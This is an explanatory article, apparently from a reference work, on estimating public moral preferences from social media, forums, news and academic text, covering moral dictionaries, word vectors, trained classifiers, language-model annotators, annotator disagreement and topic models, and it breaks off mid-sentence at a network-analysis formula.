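# Inferring public moral preferences from social media, news, academic writing and forums: methods and biases

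## What does it mean to infer moral preferences from text?

Inferring public moral preferences from text means using people's social media posts, forum comments, news articles and academic papers to estimate what they consider right or wrong, or what they put first when moral concerns conflict. Social scientists use these estimates to study public opinion, and some AI developers want them as a source of human values for their systems. Computational work in this field is recent. In *Values, Ethics, Morals?*, Vida, Simon and Lauscher (2023) reviewed 92 papers on morality in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. The earliest paper dates from 2006, and most appeared after 2018.

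Suppose a developer is building a relationship-advice chatbot and wants to know whether the public thinks it is wrong to read a partner's messages. The developer has no survey, only a million posts that mention partners and phones. Those posts are relevant to four different questions.

The easiest question to answer is how often people mention snooping, because the mentions can be counted. The count measures attention, so a celebrity divorce involving a text message could double it in a week without changing anyone's mind about snooping.

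Identifying which values people invoke takes more work, because someone has to decide that "I had a right to know" appeals to honesty and "that phone is mine" to privacy. People on opposite sides can also invoke the same value. A wife who searched her husband's phone and the husband who calls the search a betrayal can both say that loyalty was at stake.

A stance is support for or opposition to a particular claim, act or policy. Complaints are easy to mistake for stances. Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, labelled tweets by Americans about pandemic lockdowns. About 6.4% of the tweets mentioned homeschooling. Most of these came from exhausted parents, many of whom still supported the lockdowns. The post "I wish I had never opened his phone" is ambiguous in the same way, because the writer may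 regret searching the phone or only what they found.

The hardest thing to recover from text is people's considered judgements, the moral views they would hold after reflection, with adequate information and without pressure from an audience. Posts contain moral talk, the moral language that people produce in front of others, which can differ from their considered judgements. Joseph and colleagues, who labelled tweets and also had survey answers from the people who wrote them, describe a related difference. Labelling tweets measures the attitudes that people express, as an annotator perceives them, while polling measures the attitudes that people perceive in themselves and report when asked. A survey answer that takes ten seconds is hardly a considered judgement either, although the respondent doesn't give it in front of followers.

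The developer asked about stance, and probably cares most about considered judgement. The cheapest measurements give frequency and values.

"Moral preference" also covers several kinds of thing. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) distinguishes values, which are broad goals that hold across situations, from norms, which are expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting, and moral judgements, which treat an act as right or wrong and license praise or blame. For example, privacy is a value, the expectation that couples ask before picking up each other's phones is a norm, and "it was wrong of you to look" is a moral judgement. A developer who collects statements of one kind and reports them as another misdescribes what was measured.

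This confusion is common. Dönmez and Falenska examined 281 papers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, and found that researchers often don't specify which of these concepts they rely on or whose views they mean to represent. In the review by Vida and colleagues, 61 of the 92 papers did not define the moral terms they used. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) examines the implicit theories of human value in 100 commonly cited alignment papers.

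### Two schemes for sorting moral content

Researchers who want to know which values a text invokes usually borrow a list of categories from psychology. In the same review, 49 of the 92 papers build on moral foundations theory, and six use the Schwartz values, the second most common choice.

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph first set out in 2004, sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its proponents regard these as innate sensitivities that each culture develops in its own way. They later proposed liberty as a sixth, and a questionnaire from 2023 splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The theory appeals to text researchers partly because it comes with a moral dictionary, a list of words, each assigned to a foundation, that software can count. Vida and colleagues found the original dictionary in 35 papers. Some psychologists,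 however, argue that all the foundations reduce to concern about harm, and others have found that answers to the standard questionnaire group together differently in different populations.

Shalom Schwartz looked for values that people in every society would recognise as goals that guide their lives. According to *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), his 1992 version has 10 values and is based on a 56-item questionnaire answered by 9,140 students and teachers in 20 countries. The refined version has 19 values and is based on a 57-item questionnaire with 6,059 participants in 10 countries. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite. The circle has four regions, with openness to change opposite conservation, and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence, the concern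 for others.

The choice of scheme strongly affects how researchers classify a dispute over searching someone's phone. Schwartz's circle places self-direction, which the phone's owner might claim, opposite security, which the person searching it might want, so the scheme predicts the conflict. Moral foundations theory has no category for privacy, so a researcher who scores posts by foundation will either find complaints about snooping under loyalty, fairness or harm, or miss them.

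### What each kind of text records

A social media post is a remark that someone chose to make to an audience at a particular moment, unprompted by a researcher. It is often short, and much of the context that would explain it, such as who the people involved are or what happened last month, is missing from the text.

A forum verdict comes closer to an answer, because both the question and the reply are explicit. On the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, usually shortened to AITA, users describe a conflict and others judge who was in the wrong, using fixed codes such as NTA (not at fault) and YTA (at fault). But the verdict concerns one conflict as one of the parties described it. Commenters who decide that a woman was not at fault for checking her boyfriend's phone after finding a stranger's earring may still think that people generally shouldn't check their partners' phones.

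News articles record what journalists and editors found worth reporting and how they framed it. The moral words in an article may come from a quoted source or a court rather than the journalist. Scholarly arguments tend to be more considered, since scholars give reasons and expect objections, but scholars are few, and a philosopher may spend ten pages on a position only to reject it. Counting papers for and against snooping would show what scholars find worth arguing about, but it would be a poor guide to how many people agree with either side.

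### Why developers turn to text, and what a survey offers

Text has real advantages over surveys. *TED-On* (Sen, Flöck and colleagues, 2019) compares surveys with digital traces, which are the posts, likes and other records that people leave on online platforms. Traces could let researchers draw conclusions about broad populations at lower cost and from larger samples. They also capture reactions to an event almost as it happens, whereas researchers can survey people about an unforeseen event only afterwards. And people who post usually don't know that anyone is studying them, so they aren't trying to impress an interviewer, although they may well be trying to impress their friends.

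Text also exists in many languages, so in principle researchers can use it to study opinions in more than one country, but they have made little use of this advantage. In the review by Vida and colleagues, 75.8% of the 33 papers that name their language deal with English, and only four papers in the whole review cover more than one language.

Surveys offer a known sample and a fixed question. For example, *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age* (Vogels and Anderson, 2020) reports on a survey of 4,860 American adults in October 2019. The polling organisation drew most of them from a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. The margin of sampling error was 2.1 percentage points. When asked whether it is ever acceptable to look through a significant other's cellphone without their knowledge, 42% said never, 28% rarely,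 21% sometimes and 8% always (Pew Research Center, 2020).

The question's wording makes two distinctions that a collection of posts cannot, however large it is. It opens with "Regardless of whether you would do it yourself", which separates judgement from conduct. 34% of adults with a partner had secretly looked through that partner's phone, and so had about one in five of those who called it unacceptable. The question also specifies that the phone's owner does not know. Since 75% of partnered adults had given their partner their phone password, a large set of posts about partners and phones will mix secret searches with ones that both partners regard as normal.

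Still, the survey covers one country in one month, and "rarely acceptable" leaves open when exceptions apply, perhaps after a lie or when there are children to protect. Posts contain many such circumstances, along with people's reasons for weighing them as they do, and this is a better reason to read posts than how many there are.

### The chain of inference

A developer needs eight steps to get from a million posts to a claim about the public, and from there to a working chatbot. Sen and colleagues describe most of these steps in an account adapted from survey research. They distinguish errors of measurement, where a researcher misreads people's views, from errors of representation, where the researcher studies the wrong people.

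1. The population. "The public" might mean American adults, everyone who speaks English, or the chatbot's future users. The developer has to choose before anyone can say whether a sample is biased.

2. Those who write. Joseph and colleagues gathered 15,160 valid Twitter accounts from survey respondents. Only 7,943 had ever sent a tweet, and 1,816 people had tweeted about face masks, in a collection that ran from April 2020 to February 2021.

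3. What they choose to say. Some norms never reach text. *Talking about privacy always feels like opening a can of worms* (2026) is a study of how couples manage phone privacy without discussing it. Two people who have settled the matter by never touching each other's phones have little to post about.

4. What the platform shows and keeps. Length limits, like buttons and moderation all affect what people write, and users may hold back a view that they expect to be unpopular. Many sites also use engagement ranking, which orders posts by how likely users are to click, reply, like or share, and so affects which posts others see and answer.

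5. What the researcher can collect. Platforms restrict access, and researchers narrow the rest with search terms. A search for "boyfriend" and "phone" will catch couples shopping for a handset and miss "I went through his texts". Researchers can filter out irrelevant posts later, but to recover the missed ones they have to repeat the collection.

6. How someone labels the text. The label may come from a moral dictionary, from a classifier (a program trained on labelled examples), from a language model or from a person. People disagree with one another here. Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 people rate the values in 5,211 posts and found low agreement. For a post that ran "Not all disabilities are visible!", every rater saw concern for others and none saw tradition, but they split over whether it expressed humility.

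7. How the researcher combines the labels. Counting each post as one vote gives prolific writers more votes. The tweets about Donald Trump that Joseph and colleagues collected numbered 485,906 and came from 3,323 people, an average of about 146 each. The researcher can count people instead, and can reweight groups to match their shares of the population, a correction called post-stratification. Someone who changed sides halfway through the year still has to go somewhere.

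8. What the developer makes the AI system do with the result. Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, offer a worked example. They use a language model to label the basic human values in posts, combine the labels with weights that say how far to amplify or dampen each value, and order a user's feed by the resulting scores.

A larger collection of posts will average out much of the random error at any link, but not the systematic error. For example, if people who have just caught a partner cheating post about phones more than contented couples do, a million posts will have the same bias as a thousand.

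### Describing a view and endorsing it

The last link moves from a descriptive claim to a normative one, a change that is easy to miss. A better survey could correct the claim that seven in ten American adults think secret phone searches are rarely or never acceptable. But the claim that nobody should search a partner's phone is normative and needs moral reasons to support it. Philosophers call the difficulty of deriving normative claims from descriptive ones the is-ought problem. Vida and colleagues note that many people may think something is right without its being ethically justified. They also point out that moral foundations theory belongs to psychology. It classifies the concerns people have, so a developer cannot use it to decide which of them should take priority.

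Researchers can easily cross the line from description to prescription without noticing. Vida and colleagues list a dozen papers in which researchers work from descriptive data, or say they do, and then build models that judge new situations. One of those models, Delphi, drew criticism for this. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues keep the two steps visible in their feed-ranking method. The labels describe which values a post expresses, and the weights, which users can set or the system can learn, prescribe how the ranking should treat those values.

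The chatbot's developer faces the same choice, but it is harder to notice. A survey or a very careful reading of posts could support a reply that most Americans disapprove of secretly reading a partner's messages. If the chatbot tells a user "you shouldn't have looked", the developer has added a moral premise. People disagree about whether widespread agreement could ever supply that premise, and collecting more posts will not settle the question.

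## How is moral content measured in a text?

The developer with a million posts about partners and phones can't read them all, so software has to do most of the labelling. Researchers use programs that count words from a list, programs that compare word vectors, classifiers trained on labelled examples, and general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. The differences are easiest to see on a single sentence. Suppose someone posts this:

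> If my father can deceive my mother for a year, she can read his texts.

Most readers will see that the writer thinks the father did wrong, and that this entitles the mother to do something she otherwise shouldn't. Yet the sentence's 15 words don't include "wrong", "right", "fair" or "privacy".

### Counting words

A dictionary program splits a text into words, looks each one up in a list, and adds one to the count for the matching word's moral foundation. The original Moral Foundations Dictionary has 324 entries, which *Morality-Based Assertion and Homophily on Social Media* breaks down into 156 whole words and 168 stems. A stem matches every word that begins with it.

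A list this short misses a lot, and several groups have expanded it. In 2019, one group added grammatical forms by hand, then added synonyms, antonyms and broader terms from a database of word relations, and had two annotators remove unsuitable words. The resulting list had 4,636 entries, each tagged with its part of speech, so that "safe" counts towards care as an adjective but not as a noun. A separate second version of the dictionary, MFD 2.0, averages about 210 words per category, compared with about 32 in the original, according to *Evolution of the Moral Lexicon*.

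Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, examined what these lists match in practice. In MFD 2.0, "father" counts towards authority and "mother" towards care. If "deceive" counts towards loyalty, as in their example, the sentence about the texts scores one point each for authority, care and loyalty, two of them just for mentioning parents. It scores none for purity or fairness, although the writer's argument, that one wrong excuses another, is about fairness.

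Word order doesn't affect the count. "If my mother can read his texts for a year, she can deceive my father" contains the same 15 words and gets the same score.

The word lists also differ. Nguyen and colleagues found only 281 words common to the original dictionary and MFD 2.0, which is 47.5% of the original and 13.8% of its successor. Some omissions look accidental. For example, MFD 2.0 contains "deify" but not "deified". A single match can also determine how a text is classified, as with a 140-word post that was classified as being about authority because it contained the word "refuse" once.

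The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary replaces the experts' lists with readers' reactions. According to the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*, more than 500 people highlighted passages that they thought reflected a given foundation in almost 1,000 news articles. The researchers then divided the number of times readers highlighted a word by the number of times they saw it. This gave each of 3,270 words five probabilities, one per foundation. Cultural Cartography's *emfd norms* shows that each word also has five sentiment scores, which measure how positive or negative the text around it was.

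Suppose readers saw "deceive" 50 times and highlighted it 20 times when looking for loyalty and 15 times when looking for fairness. The word would then add 0.40 to loyalty and 0.30 to fairness, so the sentence about the texts would now score on fairness too. But readers highlight whole passages, so ordinary words also get probabilities from appearing beside moral ones. This may be why Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between a text's length and its number of matches, compared with 0.59 for the original dictionary. Dividing the number of matches by the length removes the correlation but doesn't help much in finding posts that have no moral content.

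### Comparing word vectors

A word vector is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a program computes from the contexts in which a word appears across a large body of text. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar numbers. To score a text for loyalty, a researcher averages the vectors of some "seed" words from the loyalty list, averages the vectors of the words in the text, and measures the angle between the two averages:

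cos(d, f) = (d · f) / (‖d‖ ‖f‖)

where d = (w₁ + … + wₙ) / n is the average of the text's n word vectors, and f = (s₁ + … + sₘ) / m is the average of the m seed words. The product d · f comes from multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and ‖d‖ is the length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

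For example, with two numbers per vector, if the text averages to (3, 4) and the loyalty words to (4, 3), their cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. If the purity words average to (−4, 3), the text's cosine with them is (−12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.

The method can score words that no dictionary lists. If the writer had used "two-time" instead of "deceive", the sentence would probably still score close to loyalty. But the average gives "deceive", one of 15 words, no more weight than "year". Averaging also discards word order, so once again the version in which the mother does the deceiving gets an identical score.

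Word vectors can also miss obvious connections. *Words and Worlds Both*, a study of how people process word meanings, reports cosine distances (1 minus the cosine), where a value near 1 means the vectors show almost no relation between the words. The distance was 0.45 between "owls" and "screech" but 1.05 between "sunglasses" and "dark". Nguyen and colleagues add that choosing good seed words remains a major practical difficulty.

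### Training a classifier

A classifier needs examples that people have labelled. The best-known collection is the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, about 35,000 tweets on seven subjects: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 American presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. At least three trained annotators labelled each tweet either as non-moral or with the virtues and vices it expressed. Each moral foundation pairs a virtue with a vice, such as loyalty with betrayal.

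Researchers usually start with a language model that has learned general patterns from large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it, which means adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions match the annotators' labels. Unlike a word count, the model takes word order and context into account. For the sentence about the texts, it might give a probability of 0.8 for loyalty, 0.6 for fairness and 0.1 for purity. The researcher would set a threshold and count any probability above it as a yes.

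Annotators often disagree, so researchers have to choose a rule for assigning labels before training a model. In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) gave a tweet a label if at least half of its annotators did, whereas Nguyen and colleagues required only one annotator. Under the one-annotator rule, 31% of the tweets concern loyalty, compared with at most 11.5% under the stricter rule in a smaller selection from the same corpus. Estimates of how often people on Twitter invoke loyalty could therefore differ almost threefold before any software classifies the tweets.

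For a while, two classifiers, MoralBERT and Mformer, set the standard. Preniqi and colleagues trained MoralBERT on posts from Twitter, Reddit and Facebook. They compared methods by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a method finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms. MoralBERT's average F1 was 11% to 32% higher than that of a dictionary, word vectors and GPT-4 given no training examples. Nguyen and colleagues trained Mformer on 87,135 examples from Twitter, Reddit and the news. They compared methods by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. Random guessing scores 0.5. Mformer improved on earlier tools by 4% to 12% on material like its training data, and by up to 17% on four other datasets.

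Newer methods build on larger language models. MoVa (2025) prompts a general model to label all the foundations together and needs no training examples. CHARM, which Fu and Rizoiu (2026) present in *Less Is Moral*, fine-tunes an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its training data include tweets in which annotators marked the words that justified each label. CHARM also uses scores from another crowd-sourced dictionary, presented in *The Extended Morality as Cooperation Dictionary (eMACD)* by Malik, Youk and colleagues. This dictionary is based on a theory that divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, including reciprocity, family values and respect for property. Reciprocity is closer than any moral foundation to the argument in the sentence about the texts. The cooperation scores also seem to help in general. When Fu and Rizoiu removed them, F1 on debate arguments fell from 0.54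 to 0.43.

The table gives F1 scores from Fu and Rizoiu's comparison. Qwen is a general language model that they used without any fine-tuning.

| Method | Tweets | News | Everyday moral rules | Short moral scenarios | Brazilian Instagram comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHARM | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
| MoVa | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| Qwen (32 billion parameters) | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
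| Mformer | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| MoralBERT | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Mformer still does best on tweets, where it had more than three times as much training material as CHARM. CHARM beats Mformer on all three kinds of text in the right-hand columns, which neither classifier trained on, but one or other of the prompted models beats CHARM on the everyday rules and the scenarios. No method does well on every kind of text, and a developer can't tell from someone else's results which will work best on posts about phones.

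### Moving a classifier to a new subject

F1 depends partly on how common a category is, so the drops from left to right in the table have several causes. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) come closer to isolating the effect of unfamiliar text. They tested a classifier on tweets after training it on either other tweets or Reddit comments. For loyalty, AUC was 0.87 after training on tweets and 0.71 after training on Reddit comments. When the classifier labelled a tweet as being about loyalty, it was correct 67% of the time after training on tweets and 44% of the time after training on Reddit comments.

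A classifier learns whatever features separate the labelled examples, and many of those features reflect the subject of the texts rather than their moral content. The word "police" may be a good sign of authority in tweets about the Baltimore protests, but it is a much weaker one in a comment that tells a woman to call the police about a stolen cat. The categories also differ in frequency between collections. Under the single-annotator rule, 11% of the comments in the Reddit corpus concern loyalty, against 31% of the tweets, so a threshold that suits one collection will flag too many or too few texts in the other. Reddit comments are also about twice as long as tweets.

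Preniqi and colleagues tried to remove dependence on the platform during training. They added a component that predicts which platform a text came from, and adjusted the main model to make those predictions fail. This pushes the main model towards patterns that hold on every platform. The method worked better on platforms not seen in training than pooling the data did, but only about as well as GPT-4 with no moral training examples.

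The phone developer would do better to start from the Reddit corpus, since 6,933 of its comments concern everyday moral life and some come from AITA and a relationship-advice forum. Someone should still label a few hundred of the developer's own posts by hand to check how well the classifier works on them.

### Language models as annotators

A researcher can also skip training and give a language model the same instructions as a human annotator. In *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), Skorski and Landowska prompted three leading models of the time to mark each foundation true if the text expressed moral values from that foundation. Given the sentence about the texts, such a model could mark fairness and explain that the father lost his claim to privacy through deceit. It could also distinguish the sentence from its reversed version.

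Skorski and Landowska found that the models typically ranked among the top quarter of human annotators. On average, the models missed 19.4% of the cases in which a foundation was present, while people missed 52.7%. The models had a higher false-positive rate, at 16.1% compared with 10.1% for people.

A month earlier, the same two researchers had reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Moral Gap*, where language models missed most cases of loyalty and purity and fine-tuned classifiers did better. Both papers tested Claude Sonnet 4 on the same collection of Reddit comments. It missed 53.5% of the loyalty cases in the July paper and 8.7% in the August paper.

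Most of that change probably comes from how they defined the right answer. In July a foundation was present if any annotator had marked it. In August they estimated from all the annotations how reliable each annotator was, and weighed the labels accordingly. The probability that a text's true label is k is proportional to

π(k) × θ₁(y₁ | k) × θ₂(y₂ | k) × …

where π(k) is how common the label is overall, and θ₁(y₁ | k) is the probability that annotator 1 would give the answer they gave if k were true.

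Suppose that 10% of comments express loyalty, and that each of three annotators marks loyalty in half of the comments that express it and in 5% of those that don't. If only one annotator marks a comment, the relative weights are 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125 for loyalty being present and 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0406 for it being absent, so the probability that the comment expresses loyalty is only 24%. If two annotators mark it, the probability is 85%. Under the July rule, loyalty counts as present in both cases, so a language model that leaves the first comment unmarked is counted as wrong.

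The August method is more sensible, since a single annotator can easily make a mistake. But it treated each language model as an additional annotator, so the model's own labels helped determine the answers it was scored against. The models also did less well at the simpler task of detecting whether a text had any moral content. On the Reddit comments, two of the three ranked at the 14th percentile of annotators.

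It is also hard to tell whether a model has found something people overlooked or has read too much into a text. Skorski and Landowska cite a comment about a stolen cat, in which the writer demanded to know why the owner hadn't called the police. No human annotator marked any moral content in it, but Claude marked care, fairness and authority, the last because the writer appealed to the police. An expert who reviewed a selection of such disputes sided with the models in most of them. Still, telling someone to report a theft may just be practical advice.

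### Anger is not disapproval

Sentiment analysis scores a text as positive or negative, and companies used it on product reviews long before researchers counted moral words. It is inexpensive and widely available, but a negative post about snooping does not always express disapproval of snooping. For example, the sentence about the texts has a bitter tone and its most emotional word is "deceive", so a sentiment program would probably score it as negative. The writer, however, is defending the search, and is angry because they value honesty.

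Confusion between a comment's tone and its moral judgement can get into the training data. The Reddit corpus records which foundation a comment concerns but not whether it describes a virtue or a vice, so Preniqi and colleagues used sentiment scores to fill the gap. A comment about loyalty with a negative tone is therefore treated as leaning towards betrayal. This will often be right, but it will be wrong for a furious comment defending a loyal friend.

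Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, tested whether sentiment helps to predict values. Five annotators labelled 50 comments by Dutch citizens on energy policy, and a language model tried to predict which values each annotator had identified. Telling the model how that annotator had labelled the sentiment did not improve its predictions, but giving it a few examples of the annotator's labels for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic together did. The study is very small, and the annotators' agreement on values was barely above chance.

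Stance detection is more specific. The program receives a text and a target, such as "secretly reading a partner's messages", and classifies the writer as favouring the target, opposing it or doing neither. The correct label is "favours" for the sentence about the texts, and "opposes" when the target is the father's behaviour.

Detecting a writer's stance from text has proved difficult. In a 2016 competition with 4,870 labelled tweets, teams had to detect stances on abortion, atheism, climate change, feminism and Hillary Clinton. None of the 19 teams beat a simple baseline that used short sequences of words and scored about 69%. In a second task the target was Donald Trump, and the best score was 56% because the teams had no labelled tweets about him to train on. Language models have since made it easier to name a new target, but the developer still has to choose one. For example, "reading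 a partner's texts", "reading them secretly" and "reading them after being lied to" are three different targets, and many people would take a different stance on each.

Morality frames record a moral foundation and, unlike a stance, the role each person plays in it. A loyalty frame has roles for the betrayer and the betrayed, and a care frame has roles for the person harmed, the person who causes the harm and the person who protects. In the sentence about the texts, the father betrays the mother. The roles switch in the reversed sentence, so frames can distinguish the two sentences, which word counts and averaged vectors cannot do.

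Using finer categories leaves fewer examples in each, and even separating virtue from vice can leave too few. Fu and Rizoiu designed CHARM to distinguish ten categories, but when they applied it to tweets about COVID-19, they merged these into five because several hardly ever occurred.

### When readers see different values

Every method described so far is trained on or tested against human labels. *Whose Values?* (2026), the final version of a study by Epstein and colleagues, examines how well people agree on such labels.

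The researchers recruited 281 American users of X (formerly Twitter), who installed a browser extension that copied posts from their feeds. They started with 265,442 posts and removed those that were private, not in English, sexually explicit or hard to understand. They then used GPT-4o to pick out posts that seemed to express rarer values, so the final set contains more values than an ordinary feed does. The 1,079 raters, also Americans, trained on practice posts and passed a short test. Each then scored 30 posts from 0 to 6 on each of the 19 Schwartz values, and a typical post had six raters.

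The researchers compared raters by rank correlation, which measures how similarly two people ranked the 19 values for a post. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Comparison with one person's ratings | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without adaptation | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o after fine-tuning | 0.294 |
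| GPT-4o after fine-tuning and personalisation | 0.334 |

For fine-tuning, the researchers used 600 posts on which raters agreed most. They also asked each rater 25 further questions about posts that had divided people in an earlier study, and used the answers to personalise the predictions.

Epstein and colleagues warn that the measure is very conservative and that its numbers are useful for comparing methods, not for judging how good each one is. Most posts express few values, so most scores are 0 and a small difference can change the ranking a lot. If one rater sees only humility in a post and another sees only caring, they agree that 17 values are absent, yet their correlation is about −0.05. If both see no values, they agree perfectly, but the correlation can't be calculated and the post is left out of the average.

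Some of the disagreement is related to raters' own values. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, personal security and independence in thought and action, how strongly raters held a value helped predict whether they would find it in a post. A rater who prizes independence may be more likely to notice it in a post about a wife who acts on her own. Raters differed most over humility, caring and dependability, and the last two come up often in arguments about relationships.

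A label reflects its annotator as well as the text. Using more annotators reduces the influence of any one person, but the average label will still reflect any outlook that most of them share. Personalised models account for disagreement between annotators by predicting what a particular reader will see in a post. This makes sense for a feed meant to suit that reader, but it is less useful for measuring public morality, because predicting a reader's interpretation doesn't in itself show what the writer values.

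### When moral posts are rare

Researchers usually test these methods on collections with plenty of moral content. In the Twitter corpus, about 41% of tweets concern care alone by the single-annotator rule. Most ordinary posts are about other things, so a classifier's results on them have to be interpreted differently.

Suppose that 2.2% of posts have moral content, which is plausible given research on everyday moral talk. Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 80% (it flags 80% of the moral posts) and a specificity of 95% (it leaves 95% of the other posts unflagged). Out of 10,000 posts, 220 are moral, and the classifier flags 176 of them. It also flags 489 of the other 9,780 posts. Of the 665 posts it flags, which are 6.65% of the total, only about 26% are moral.

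In a collection where 40% of posts contain moral content, 91% of the posts the same classifier flags would contain it. A developer who has read only the test results will expect a similar share.

Finding more of the moral posts would barely raise the share of flagged posts that are moral. That share would be 31% with perfect sensitivity, but 64% if specificity rose from 95% to 99% instead. This is a reason for caution about using language models as annotators, because their main advantage in Skorski and Landowska's results was that they missed less moral content. At the average error rates reported there, a foundation that appears in 2.2% of posts would be present in only about 10% of the posts the models flagged. The true figure may be higher if posts about topics such as football scores are easier to dismiss than the tweets, news passages and Reddit comments used to calculate those averages.

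Fu and Rizoiu checked CHARM against human labels for 100 tweets about COVID-19. It ranked the tweets well, with an AUC of 0.84, but they advise caution about its estimates for the rarer categories.

False alarms also make changes look smaller than they are. If moral posts doubled from 2.2% to 4.4% of the total, the share flagged by the classifier in the example would rise only from 6.65% to 8.3%, and a researcher who relied on that share would report an increase of about 25%.

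## How are many texts combined into a picture of public morality?

After software labels the posts about partners and phones, the developer has a million labels but still needs to estimate what the public thinks. That requires deciding which posts to group together and how much weight to give each. Depending on those decisions, the same labels can support very different conclusions.

### Grouping texts by subject

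A topic model groups texts by the words that tend to occur together in them. One widely used model, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), treats a topic as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the collection, and a document as a mixture of topics. The probability that a word picked at random from document d is w is then

p(w | d) = Σₖ p(w | k) × p(k | d)

where p(w | k) is the probability of the word in topic k, and p(k | d) is that topic's share of the document. For example, a post about a searched phone might be 60% relationships and 40% phones. If "phone" has a probability of 0.001 in the relationships topic and 0.05 in the phones topic, it should make up 0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 2.06% of the post's words.

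The program estimates both sets of probabilities from the words alone. One common procedure starts by assigning every word in every document to a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each, favouring topics that are common in that document and in which that word is common. After many passes, words that often appear in the same documents end up in the same topics. The researcher chooses the number of topics beforehand and has to name the topics afterwards.

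LDA ignores word order, and it relates "texts" to "messages" only if they occur in similar posts. A newer approach uses a language model to turn each whole text into a vector, called an embedding, and then groups the vectors that are close together. "He went through my texts" and "my boyfriend read my messages" share only one word, but their vectors should be close. One way to group the vectors is K-means, which starts with K arbitrary centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts' vectors, and repeats until the assignments stop changing.

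Embeddings have drawbacks too. Standard K-means puts each text in a single cluster, which suits a tweet better than a long story that involves money, a wedding and in-laws. A soft version lets a text belong partly to several clusters. People also can't interpret the numbers in an embedding, whereas they can read a topic's most probable words.

### Forty-seven topics from AITA

Nguyen, Lyall and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping Topics in 100,000 Real-Life Moral Dilemmas*, tried both approaches on AITA posts and found LDA the most suitable. They fitted the model to 102,998 posts from before 2020, with a vocabulary of 10,463 words. Tests of its predictions on unseen posts suggested using about 40 clusters. Several of these were uninformative and each contained more than 15% of the posts, so the researchers raised the number to 70.

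Three of the authors then looked at each cluster's ten most probable words, three most typical posts and three random posts, and independently gave it a name. They chose identical names for 17 clusters and near-synonyms for 41, settled nine more by discussion, and couldn't agree on the last three. They merged clusters that ended up with the same name, including five called "family", which left 47 topics covering 93.5% of the posts. The number of topics therefore depends on the authors' judgement as well as the data, and another team could reasonably have kept different kinds of family conflict apart.

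Nguyen and colleagues checked the topic names by asking 285 people to read posts and choose any of the model's four most probable topics that fitted. On posts from 2020, which were not used to train the model, readers picked the most probable topic 59.2% of the time and at least one of the top two 81.9% of the time. When the researchers replaced the third and fourth topics with random ones, readers picked each of these only about 8% of the time, so they weren't just accepting whatever was on the list.

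Readers often chose more than one topic, so the researchers described each post by its top two. They measured how often two topics occurred together with pointwise mutual information:

PMI(k, k′) = log₂ [p(k, k′) / (p(k) × p(k′))]

If 10% of posts concern food and 2% concern race, 0.2% of posts would concern both by chance. If 0.4% actually do, the PMI is log₂(0.4/0.2) = 1. A negative PMI means the topics occur together less often than chance would predict.

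Race often occurred with jokes, and children with religion, as one might expect, but race also occurred with food, and restaurants with music. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that some everyday subjects produce conflict in combination even when neither is especially moral on its own. PMI can't distinguish this from the possibility that the subjects often occur together anyway, since many restaurants play music. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how often people mention both subjects when they aren't describing a conflict.

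The combination of topics also affected which words were associated with blame. In posts about time and work, words about independence were more common when the writer was judged at fault, but in posts about communication and money they were less common. A researcher who pooled all the posts could miss both patterns.

Topic models can give texts with opposing moral positions nearly the same mixture of topics. "She had every right to read his texts" and "she had no right to read his texts" are an example, because they contain almost the same words. Embeddings also often place such sentences close together. A topic's size, like any count of mentions, measures how much attention a subject gets, not which moral position people take on it. In the last three days of 2019, for example, the share of AITA posts about family and celebrations rose and the share about school and driving fell, presumably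 because of the holidays.

The phone developer can therefore use a topic model to find relevant posts, but needs stance detection to learn what the writers think. Counting moral words is a poor substitute for stance detection. When Nguyen and colleagues applied MFD 2.0 to the top-scoring comments on posts about phones, they found no moral words in more than half.

### Connecting the people who write

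Topic models ignore who wrote each text. Network analysis represents people as nodes and the connections between them as edges. An edge can stand for a reply, a share, a follow or membership of the same forum. These connections have different meanings, since people mostly share posts they like but may reply with an insult.

Community detection looks for groups of people with more edges among them than chance would produce. A common measure of how well a proposed division does this is modularity:

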